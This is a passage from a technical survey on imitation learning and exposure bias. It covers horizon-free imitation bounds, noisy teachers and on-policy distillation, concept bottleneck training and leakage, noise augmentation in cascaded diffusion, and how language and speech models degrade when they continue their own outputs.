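For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard reason to expect trouble from plain imitation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2024 theorem by Foster and colleagues in which the loss does not depend on the number of steps.

The argument is easiest to follow for a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the learner has 10,000 recordings of complete runs and chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. It keeps any candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of every recording. A candidate that differs from the expert at least once in a fraction p of runs passes this test with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. When p is 0.2%, that is about two in a billion, so it is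 very unlikely that any of the million candidates differs from the expert in more than 0.2% of runs and still passes, regardless of how many steps a run has.

This agrees with the quadratic bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed as T grows. At a fixed ε of 0.001, longer runs contain more mistakes. The new argument instead fixes the number of recordings. Longer recordings provide more steps to learn from, so the guaranteed limit of 0.2% faulty runs stays the same. If a faulty run contains only one or two departures, the error rate per step must shrink in proportion to 1/T. The expected loss is at most 0.002 when a faulty run has a total loss of 1, as with a wrong final answer, but it can reach 0.002T when every step of the run adds a loss of 1.

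The general theorem also covers experts that choose at random among several actions, as a writer does. It measures the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's complete runs and the expert's. The Hellinger distance compares two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical. For n recordings and |Π| candidate policies, the squared distance is at most

2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the learner's average is lower than the expert's by no more than the distance itself.

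The theorem requires training with the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the expert's action. This is the usual loss for next-token prediction, and minimising it is maximum-likelihood training, so it also fits the distribution of complete texts. The theorem also requires that training find the best candidate model, that the set of candidates not grow with T, and that one candidate match the expert exactly. A network can keep the set from growing by using the same parameters at every position. An exact match is much less realistic when the expert is a human writer, or when a small student model imitates a large teacher.

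### When the learner cannot match the expert

When no available model matches the expert exactly, the error can again grow with the horizon H, the number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed cases in which the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, but log-loss training picks a model whose squared distance is of order ε² × H. If the best model's squared distance were 0.0001, the chosen model's could be around 0.1 over 1,000 steps, up to a constant factor.

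Training can select the worse of two models. As an extreme case, suppose one model agrees with the expert on all but one text in ten thousand and gives that text a probability of zero. Its log loss is infinite, so training selects a model that is slightly wrong at every token, and whose errors accumulate over the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the problem can persist even when no model assigns probabilities close to zero.

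They also modified the log loss so that the factor is never much worse than H, and proved that no objective that sums a separate loss for each token can do much better in general. That limit also applies to the objectives used in training on the learner's own states. The recordings contain enough information to avoid the factor, but the known method is too slow to use. For one simple class of models, they proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing it.

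A learner can pick exactly the same token as the expert, but a continuous action, such as a steering angle, will almost always be slightly off, so the learner can't realistically be expected to match the expert over a whole run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic learner's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away quickly. The result matters more for robots than for text, and it is a reason not to assume that the horizon-free theorem carries over from text to robots.

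Access to the expert during the learner's own runs can help when the learner is too small to copy the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can represent the value of each action, meaning the total reward that follows if the expert takes over afterwards. These values may be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, an expert who chooses among equally good routes by some complicated habit is hard to copy, but the routes all have the same value.

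Viano and colleagues gave an algorithm that needs only these values and queries the expert during the learner's own runs. The number of queries grows as a power of the horizon. They also proved that an algorithm limited to recordings generally needs an amount of data that depends on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. In simulated control tasks, their algorithm beat plain imitation, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. This benefit of querying the expert is separate from the reduction from T²ε to uTε.

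### When the expert makes mistakes

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own outputs, often beats plain imitation even when student and teacher have the same architecture, so a mismatch in capacity does not readily explain the advantage. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the teacher's mistakes explain it. In the paper's model, a noisy expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution. The learner's goal is to match the good policy without the noise.

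They proved that a learner limited to recordings may need a number proportional to (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, even if it knows the level and distribution of the noise. The reasoning is the popular (1 − e)ⁿ argument applied to the teacher's recordings. For example, if any slip leads to a dead end and the decisive choice comes after 100 steps, only about one recording in 38,000 reaches that choice when η is 0.1.

Once a learner that chooses its own actions has learned the earlier steps, it can reach the decisive choice every time. It then asks the noisy expert what to do and gets the right answer at least 90% of the time. A few repetitions are enough to learn the right choice, because the expert's errors do not affect where the learner goes next. In the corresponding bound, the noise contributes a factor of (1 − η)⁻², which is about 1.2 here, instead of a factor in the tens of thousands.

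This does not contradict Foster's theorem, since plain imitation still learns to match whoever produced the recordings. If that expert was noisy, the learner reproduces the noise. That may be acceptable when the noise is harmless variation in wording, but it is a poor result when a single slip ruins a long calculation.

When the noise is known, the number of on-policy runs the learner needs grows at most with H². When the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues require a deterministic good policy and noise that always leaves the right action more likely than any wrong one. The number of runs then does not depend on the horizon. A teacher that makes the same mistake every time on a certain kind of problem breaks the second condition, and asking it again would not correct the mistake.

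Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea by teaching small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. Their noisy teacher had a 0.2 probability of error at each token and was designed to produce only noise after its first error, so it could not recover. The two methods based on the theory reached perfect accuracy. Plain imitation and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. With a clean teacher, plain imitation learned fastest, which is consistent with Foster's theorem.

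The standard on-policy methods failed because they sampled the student's tokens at random, while the successful methods always took the student's most likely token. Random sampling adds errors to the student's own history, and after an error this teacher's guidance was worthless. In a second test, on school mathematics problems, the teacher had about a billion parameters and the student 270 million. Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher's sampling so random that it solved none of the problems. Only one of their two methods then achieved any accuracy. With the teacher at its normal setting, all the on-policy methods beat plain imitation, but the student was too small to match the teacher exactly, so noise was not the only possible reason for their advantage.

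## Experiments that swap true intermediate labels for predicted ones

Several experiments change only whether a pipeline's downstream model trains on true labels or on the upstream model's predictions. The swap often makes little difference, and in one recent case training on predictions made results worse overall.

### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues made the comparison on two tasks. The first is the knee x-ray task described earlier, with ten clinical findings and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. In the second, a network predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from a photograph of a bird, and a linear classifier uses them to pick one of 200 species. The findings and attributes are the "concepts", and they are the only information about the image that the downstream model receives.

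In independent training, the downstream model learns from true concepts and receives predicted ones only when it is used. In sequential training, the developers first train the concept predictor, then train the downstream model on its predictions. In joint training, they train both at once, minimising a weighted sum of the error in the final answer and the error in the concepts.

| Training | X-ray error | Bird error |
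|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 |

The x-ray figures are root mean squared errors, measured in grades, and the bird figures are the share of wrong answers. The ranges cover two standard deviations across training runs.

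The first two rows show the effect of the swap, because both methods train the concept predictor the same way. Training on predictions lowers the error by 0.017 on x-rays and raises it by 0.003 on birds. Both differences are smaller than the spread of the independent results. Joint training clearly helps on birds, but it also changes the concept predictor, so the improvement is not evidence about the mismatch.

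Errors in the predicted concepts still make the final predictions much less accurate. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested an x-ray grader trained on true findings. Its root mean squared error was 0.16 when given true findings and 0.44 when given predicted ones. A grader trained on predicted findings (sequential training) reached 0.42. In mean squared error, switching to predicted findings added 0.168, and training on them removed 0.017 of that, about a tenth. A developer with this pipeline would probably gain more from improving the concept predictor than from retraining the grader.

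### When a person corrects the concepts

One purpose of a concept bottleneck is to let an expert correct the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. On x-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained grader did better than the other two, although it had done slightly worse with none replaced. On birds, corrections also helped most after independent training.

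The ranking reverses because the grader trained on predictions is now the one receiving inputs unlike its training data. It learned to give unreliable findings less weight, and it keeps doing so after a radiologist has corrected them. In the earlier linear example, where the refitted rule shrank every reading by a third, the clean-trained rule has the lower average error once a person corrects more than 60% of the cases.

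The form of the classifier's inputs and the type of grader also affected how well corrections worked. In the bird task, the sequential and joint classifiers took unbounded scores as inputs, so the experimenters replaced each corrected "yes" with the 95th percentile of the training scores and each corrected "no" with the 5th. A joint model that took probabilities instead responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was higher (0.224 versus 0.199). On x-rays, a linear grader benefited less from corrections than a nonlinear one, even after independent training, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

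The bird labels are also a poor stand-in for what a person would see in each photograph. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree in only about 82% of cases. The two can differ when a leg is out of view, for example, or when the sexes have different plumage.

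Classifiers that received the annotations for each photograph identified the species only 37.5% of the time, compared with 76% for the independent model using predicted attributes. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But the difference suggests that the attribute predictor relies partly on the species' overall appearance, and that its outputs partly encode the species. A person who corrects an attribute after looking at the photograph may enter a value that does not fit this encoding. The x-ray results are better evidence about corrections, because radiologists recorded the findings for each image.

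### Extra information in the predictions

The exact value of a predicted concept score can carry information that a yes-or-no label cannot, an effect researchers call leakage. This complicates the comparison with models trained on true labels, because some of the accuracy of a model trained on predictions may come from the extra information rather than from learning to handle errors.

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by training x-ray models with only one of the ten findings. With joint training, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the finding, close to the 0.42 with all ten. A grader that received the true value of the same single finding had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, so the jointly trained score must have carried information about the grade beyond the finding itself.

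The sequential and independent models came much closer to the grader with the true finding. But the sequential model had a lower error than that grader for nine of the ten findings and the same error for the tenth, so it probably benefited from some leakage too. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only method that works as intended.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed more directly that sequential training does not prevent leakage. They trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using images that contained neither. The true labels were all "no", so a classifier using them to tell odd digits from even ones should have 50% accuracy. A second network, trained on the first one's scores instead, reached 69%. The score for "4" depends on how far an image lies from the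 first network's boundary between fours and other digits, so it reflects the digit's shape even when the true label is always "no".

In another test, the right answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had concept labels for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two has an AUROC (the ranking measure called discrimination for the medical risk models) of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third property.

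Leakage becomes a practical problem when someone corrects a concept, because the correction can erase the extra information carried by the predicted value. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with very little weight on predicting the findings accurately, replacing its predicted findings with the true ones made its grade predictions slightly worse.

An obvious precaution against leakage is to train the model's two parts independently and round each predicted concept to yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats such models as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no features can capture a good deal about simple images. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), training the parts independently also lowers accuracy, since neither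 part can adjust to the other during training.

Accuracy falls most when the concepts omit something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reduced the bird task to 22 attributes. An independently trained model then identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3%, predicted the attributes about as well, and had a higher average accuracy over a series of corrections.

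The second model's training included an extra term for the error in the final answer when all the concepts have their true values. Independent training is the extreme case, where the downstream model is trained on this term alone. With the extra term, the model learns from both predicted and true concepts, so it can do well with either. Without it, several leaky models barely benefited from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage can be harmless if the extra information is complete and stays separate from the values that a person edits.

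People rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them can make the answer worse. Suppose a grade depends on the difference between two widths in the joint, and the concept predictor overestimates both by 1 mm. The difference is still right, but if a radiologist corrects only one width, it will be wrong by 1 mm. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correction can do any amount of harm, even in a model that comes arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions for benign leakage.

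In the experiments, the extra training term reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few. A second added term penalized any further correction that raised the error. Together, the two terms made harmful corrections much rarer and milder without reducing accuracy before correction.

### Generated images as inputs

Image generators provide a clearer test of whether the mismatch itself causes the loss. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (Ho, Saharia and colleagues, 2021) chains several such models. The first generates a small image, and the next enlarges it and adds detail. The enlarging model trains on real photographs and shrunken copies of them, but in use it receives small images from the first model.

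The experiments measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. A single model generating images of 64 by 64 pixels had an FID of 2.35, while a two-stage chain that started at 16 by 16 pixels had a much worse FID of 6.02.

The remedy was to add random noise to the small images, in training and in use, and to give the enlarging model the noise level as an input. The noise hides fine details, so the model learns to rely on the broad layout and generate the details itself. With moderate noise the FID fell to 3.41, and with heavy noise it fell to 2.13, better than the single model.

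This improvement alone does not identify the cause. Adding noise to training data often helps a network generalise, whether or not there is a mismatch. Ho and colleagues therefore trained one enlarging model to handle every noise level, in a larger chain that went from 32 to 64 pixels, and varied the noise at the time of generation. They did this once with generated small images and once with shrunken real photographs from the training set:

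| Noise level (of 4,000 steps) | FID with generated inputs | FID with real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 0.76 |
| 251 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| 501 | 1.48 | 0.92 |
| 1,001 | 1.49 | 0.98 |
| 1,501 | 1.54 | 1.11 |

With real inputs, any noise makes the result worse, and more noise makes it worse still. The same happened with real photographs that the model had not seen in training. Noise therefore removes useful information and has no general benefit for this model. With generated inputs, some noise helps, but too much hurts. The enlarging model is the same in both cases, so the benefit must come from hiding something found only in generated images. Ho and colleagues conclude that without noise the model enlarges false details.

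The benefit in the larger chain is less certain than the table suggests. The FIDs above compare the output with the training photographs. On separate validation photographs, the FID with generated inputs hardly changed, at 2.46 without noise and between 2.44 and 2.56 with it. The benefit is clear in the smaller chain, where the FID on validation photographs fell from 5.84 to 2.79. The first model in that chain produces much smaller images, so the enlarging model has far more to fill in.

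The kind of disturbance also matters. When the task was enlarging images to 128 or 256 pixels, early trials with noise failed, but blurring half of the small training images reduced the FID from 7.26 to 6.18 at 256 pixels. Sahak, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Robust Image Super-Resolution in the Wild*, later combined noise with artificial blur and compression to enlarge real photographs of unknown quality. Their model's FID was 24.3 on one set of photographs, compared with 34.2 without the noise and 85.8 without any of these disturbances. If developers can find a disturbance that hides the upstream model's errors, they can therefore reduce the mismatch without running that model during training.

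### Tags, parsers and several candidates

Language researchers faced the same choice in older pipelines. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb or other type, and a parser uses these tags to work out the structure of the sentence. The sentences used to train parsers come with tags that people have checked, called gold tags. Testing a parser with gold tags overestimates how well it will do in normal use, where the tags come from a tagger. The fair comparison is between a parser trained on gold tags and one trained on predicted tags, both tested with predicted tags.

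If the tagger and the parser are trained on the same sentences, the tagger will make too few mistakes when it predicts tags for the parser's training. Suppose it tags 99.5% of words correctly in those sentences and 97% in new ones. The parser would then receive one wrong tag in every 200 words during training and six in every 200 in use, so it would still rely on the tags too much.

Jackknifing avoids training the parser on tags from a tagger that has already seen the same sentences. Developers split the sentences into, say, ten parts, train a tagger on nine and use it to tag the tenth. They repeat this, leaving out a different part each time, until every part is tagged. The parser trains on these tags, and in use it gets its tags from a tagger trained on all ten parts. The method requires ten extra training runs, and the tagging errors in training match those in use only approximately, because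 each of the ten taggers was trained on slightly less data than the final one.

In sequential training of concept bottlenecks, the concept predictor usually labels the same images it learned from. Zhang and colleagues describe sequential training as having no mismatch between training and use, but in their own bird experiments, accuracy was much lower on test photographs than on training ones. This gap may be one reason sequential training did no better than independent training on the birds.

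Another approach keeps the clean-trained parser and changes what it receives. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006), Finkel, Manning and Ng sampled a set of labels at each stage according to the model's probabilities, passed it on, and repeated the whole process many times. The most common final answer won. In a pipeline with tags t, a sentence x and a parse y, this approximates

P(y | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(y | t, x)

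Suppose the tagger assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible taggings. The first leads to one parse, and the other two both lead to another. Passing on only the most probable tagging gives the first parse, while sampling favours the second, which has a total probability of 60%. Sampling improved Finkel and colleagues' results on identifying who did what to whom in a sentence and on judging whether one text follows from another.

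Training on gold tags is right for this method because the last factor in the formula is the probability of a parse given a particular tagging. The tagger's probabilities account for uncertainty about the tags, as long as they are accurate. Because the method applies the rule to each candidate before combining the results, it also handles nonlinear rules and thresholds, where passing on a single best estimate fails.

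### A retriever that learns better from correct histories

In all these pipelines, the correct final answer doesn't depend on what the upstream model predicts. A knee has the same grade whether or not the concept predictor detects the bone spur. But when a system works in several steps, a wrong early step can change what the next step should be.

In *S2LMR*, Hu and Ji (2026) studied a retriever, a model that searches a long text for the passages needed to answer a question. To answer "Where was the apple before the bathroom?", it has to find three facts in turn, and each search depends on the passages it has already found. A previous system trained each later search on the passages the model had already picked, to prepare it for its own mistakes. Hu and Ji compared this with teacher forcing, which trains each later search on the correct passages instead.

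At the length used in training, about 2,000 tokens, a retriever trained on its own picks and a matched model trained on correct histories differed by no more than 0.04 in the share of questions for which they found exactly the right facts. The difference grew with longer texts. At about 10 million tokens, with 400,000 passages to choose from, the retriever trained on its own picks ranked a wrong passage above the right one in 12 of 100 test cases, compared with 4 for the matched model. As the number of passages increased from 100 to 400,000, the first retriever's failure rate at an early step rose from 0.4% to 10%, while the matched model's stayed below 3%.

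Hu and Ji attribute the harm to noisy supervision. After a wrong pick, the training target is still the next passage in the correct chain, even though nothing in the wrong passage leads to it. Learning this false connection narrows the model's margin between right and wrong passages. A narrow margin is enough to pick the right passage from 100 candidates but not from 400,000. The evidence comes from one synthetic task with few test cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other retrievers.

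The same experiments also include a mismatch between training and use that was worth removing. Retrievers are often trained against wrong passages taken from other questions, which are easy to reject. In use, the wrong passages come from the same text as the right ones and mention the same people and objects. Training against the easy passages reduced the share of questions for which the retriever found exactly the right facts from 0.99 to 0.28. Using wrong passages from the same text makes training more like use and keeps every target correct.

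This difference largely explains when training on predictions helps. It helps when the target is still right for the predicted input and the predictions contain the same kinds of errors as in use. If the right next step depends on earlier ones, developers also need a new target for each mistaken history, which the expert provides in DAgger. Without new targets, teacher forcing can be the better choice, particularly when the model makes few mistakes in use and so seldom meets histories missing from its training.

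## Experiments on language models that continue their own text

A language model that continues its own text resembles the retriever, because each step depends on earlier ones that may be wrong. Experimental results differ on how much harm this does. Some studies found a loss of about 1%, while others found errors 60% or 70% higher than on correct text. The studies used different measures and text lengths, which probably explains part of the difference.

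### Measuring excess error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, compared a language model with a reference model whose predictions they treated as correct. For a given history, the error is the average of log(o/p) over the tokens that the reference might choose next. Here o is the probability that the reference gives to the token, and p is the probability that the tested model gives to it. The error is zero when the two models agree. Let ε be the average error per token when the history is correct text, and let R, the regret, be the total error over l tokens when the tested model wrote the history itself. The excess accumulated error is

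(R − lε) / (lε)

Suppose ε is 0.02 and the text has 100 tokens. If the model predicted as well from its own text as from correct text, the total error would be 2. If the error instead stays at 0.02 for the first 50 tokens and doubles to 0.04 for the other 50, the total is 3, an excess of 50%.

Arora and colleagues applied the measure to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It continued 20,000 passages from Wikipedia, each from its first 50 tokens, up to a length of 512. The result depended heavily on how the model picked its tokens:

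| Method of picking tokens | Excess error | Share of repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Search for a likely sequence (five candidates) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Random sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with extra randomness | 25% | 0.16 |

The excess grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so the total error grew faster than the length. Arora and colleagues describe this growth as near-quadratic, as in the bound from imitation learning. But the excess is far below the worst case, since the bound T²ε would allow 49,900% over 500 tokens. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gap that widens along the response, in models that answer questions about images. That gap is in accumulated error, so it would widen even if the excess per token stayed constant.

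Perplexity, the standard score for next-token prediction, did not reveal the problem. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on correct text, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. The two-state model gave a reason to expect this, because a test on correct histories does not measure recovery.

Exposure bias may not have caused the whole excess. The reference model, another copy of GPT-2 with additional training on Wikipedia, also learned by teacher forcing, so it may predict poorly after a garbled passage. The tested model had no such additional training, and its text may have drifted away from the style of Wikipedia. Extra randomness should put more unlikely tokens into the history, yet it lowered the excess from 39% to 25%. The measure may therefore reflect repetitive text more than the number of mistakes.

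### Earlier evidence in both directions

Some of the clearest early evidence of harm came from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on medical text and four other kinds, including film subtitles and the Koran. They counted hallucinations, translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one model translated a verse about not listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines." Hallucinations made up 1–2% of translations of medical text and 33–35% of translations of the other kinds.

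Researchers estimated the contribution of exposure bias by training translation models further on the models' own translations, raising the probability of those closer to the correct translation. Hallucinations on unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another, while quality on medical text hardly changed. If the extra training completely removed exposure bias and had no other effect, exposure bias accounted for about a fifth of the hallucinations.

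Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that a model gave to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. On the unfamiliar texts, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a translation that opened wrongly could continue as a fluent medical sentence with no further loss of probability. The same trend appeared on medical text, but there the model gave the correct opening a much higher probability. In terms of the two-state model, recovery was rare in both settings, and slips were much rarer on medical text.

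Other work found almost no loss in quality. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained language models on Wikipedia and had them continue passages from real articles and passages the models had written. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should be much better. Several automatic scores differed by about 1% or less, and the difference did not grow as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters, who scored quality from 0 to 5, gave the continuations an average of 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own.

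The models also recovered from much worse preceding text. When He and colleagues had them continue a real passage whose words had been shuffled, one quality score fell by 6–10%, but the drop shrank as the models wrote more.

In another test, He and colleagues used a measure similar to that of Arora and colleagues. They generated a training set with one language model and trained a smaller model on it, so they knew the correct probabilities exactly, which gave them a better reference than Arora and colleagues had. The smaller model's predictions were only 1–2% further from the correct ones after its own text than after correct text. However, the passages were much shorter than those in the later study by Arora and colleagues. The distance measure used by He and colleagues also has an upper limit, while log(o/p) has none, so a few very bad passages can raise the average much more in the later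 study. Nobody has applied both measures to the same texts, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

He et al. acknowledge that a model that ignores its history would pass their tests, because bad histories could not harm it. Any fluent continuation also scores well on their quality measures, even if it follows a wrong date early in an article. In a calculation, by contrast, an early wrong number can make everything after it wrong.

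### Planted errors in a long calculation

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task in which every step is easy and depends on the one before. The model receives a list of 100 common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or have to work out a plan, so its mistakes are failures of execution.

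The main experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of runs with a mistake would not have passed half until turn 69.

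Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the constant error rate in the (1 − e)ⁿ argument. Each turn counts as right if the model adds the new value correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make the later turns wrong. For example, if the previous total is 57 instead of 50 and the next word is worth 10, the right answer is 67.

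Either the growing length of the history or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, so that histories with different error rates had the same length.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Errors planted in the history reduced accuracy more than length did, and accuracy fell consistently and sharply as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

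Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but were no better at handling errors in the history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too lost accuracy as the share of planted errors rose. Models that answer directly are unlikely to have scored badly by ignoring the wrong total and working out the true one, since even the large ones could not reliably add more than six values in a single turn.

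### Reasoning and shorter histories

The result was different for Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models with reinforcement learning helped, because it rewards right answers instead of likely continuations. They also suggest that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns helped, because the model then approaches each turn more independently.

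Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models may have avoided the faulty totals by going back to the words, rather than learning to handle faulty totals. If so, they would have no protection when an earlier answer is the only record of something, such as a decision made twenty steps before.

Gemma3 models told to think step by step still lost accuracy as the planted errors increased. This test is harder to interpret because these models stop reasoning unless the history contains earlier reasoning, so the experimenters had to generate reasoning to match each planted answer. Asking models to check their previous total before each answer did not solve the problem either.

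One Gemma3 model sustained the task for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. Shortening the history suits this task because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new word. It removes old errors as well as reducing length, so the improvement does not show whether the errors or the length had hurt performance.

### Different failures in the same run

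A single accuracy figure can hide several kinds of failure. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of processing the record. Over 20 runs, Serval separately scored the count, the processing of the current record and the recognition of duplicates.

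The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in processing the current record stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% of steps. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

The model was no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. But it missed many codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in a run, and it began to mistake new codes for old ones. The rise in errors remained when Serval counted only steps whose history contained no errors of any kind, so the model's own mistakes do not explain all of it. However, this check rests on only five late errors on each of two machines.

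In a second experiment, at about step 100, Serval changed the latest count in the history to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. All these later steps would be right under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, because the model correctly added one each time. Carrying a wrong value forward is therefore a different problem from the one in the running-total task, where models make new mistakes more often after seeing old ones.

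The count also failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, although the block contained no wrong counts. The inserted text added only about 800 tokens to a prompt of about 5,900 at step 100. Runs without it had far longer prompts by step 400 and made no counting errors, so length alone can't explain the failure. Adding a list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors but also made the count fail in every run.

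Reminding the model of the true count before each record prevented counting errors in all 20 runs of a 200-step test, even with the irrelevant text. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the model miscounted in 19 runs. In practice, the reminder would need a reliable source of the count outside the model.

### A large gap in speech

Continuing from its own output can worsen a model's results much more outside text. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to turn noisy recordings into clean speech. The models represent sound as tokens and predict each clean token from the noisy recording and the preceding clean tokens. They measured intelligibility by running a speech recogniser on the resulting speech and comparing the words with those it recognised in the original clean recording.

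The table gives the percentage of wrong words for three ways of turning sound into tokens. The last column is for similar models that do not use earlier output.

| Tokens | Correct history | Own history | Own history, after training on it | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| DAC | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| WavLM | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

With EnCodec tokens, switching from the correct history to the model's own history doubled the error rate. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because the correct history describes the speech that the model has to recover. But five final rounds of training without teacher forcing removed about 70% of the increase, so most of it was avoidable. Before those rounds, all three models did worse than the ones that did not use their earlier output.

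Della Libera and colleagues note that errors of this kind seem to matter less in text. They point out that EnCodec and DAC use several tokens for each moment of sound and the model predicts them all at once, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. The task also has only one correct output, whereas a Wikipedia passage has many acceptable continuations.

### Unfamiliarity, imitation and length

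These experiments suggest three explanations for why models do worse on their own text. The first is exposure bias in the strict sense, meaning that the model wasn't trained on text containing its own mistakes.

Imitating the context is a different problem. In human writing, a page with many wrong sums is more likely than a careful page to contain another wrong sum. A model that predicts text well should learn this pattern, so more training on the same kind of text would not remove it. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point when they compare self-conditioning with the useful ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

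Length alone can also reduce accuracy, as it did in the smaller models even when the history was correct, but it can't explain the effect of planted errors in histories of equal length.

An experiment on emotion recognition isolates the effect of content even more clearly. In *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that track a speaker's emotional state through a recording. Such a system often feeds the model's previous label back to it at each step. Liu and colleagues kept the audio the same and changed only this label. For one model, they tried each of six emotions as the previous label on 120 short clips.

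The model was right 72.5% of the time without a previous label and 30.4% of the time with one. It repeated a wrong label in 71% of cases, although the rate varied from 5% to 98% depending on the emotion. The rate stayed above 59% with every prompt tested, including instructions to ignore the label.

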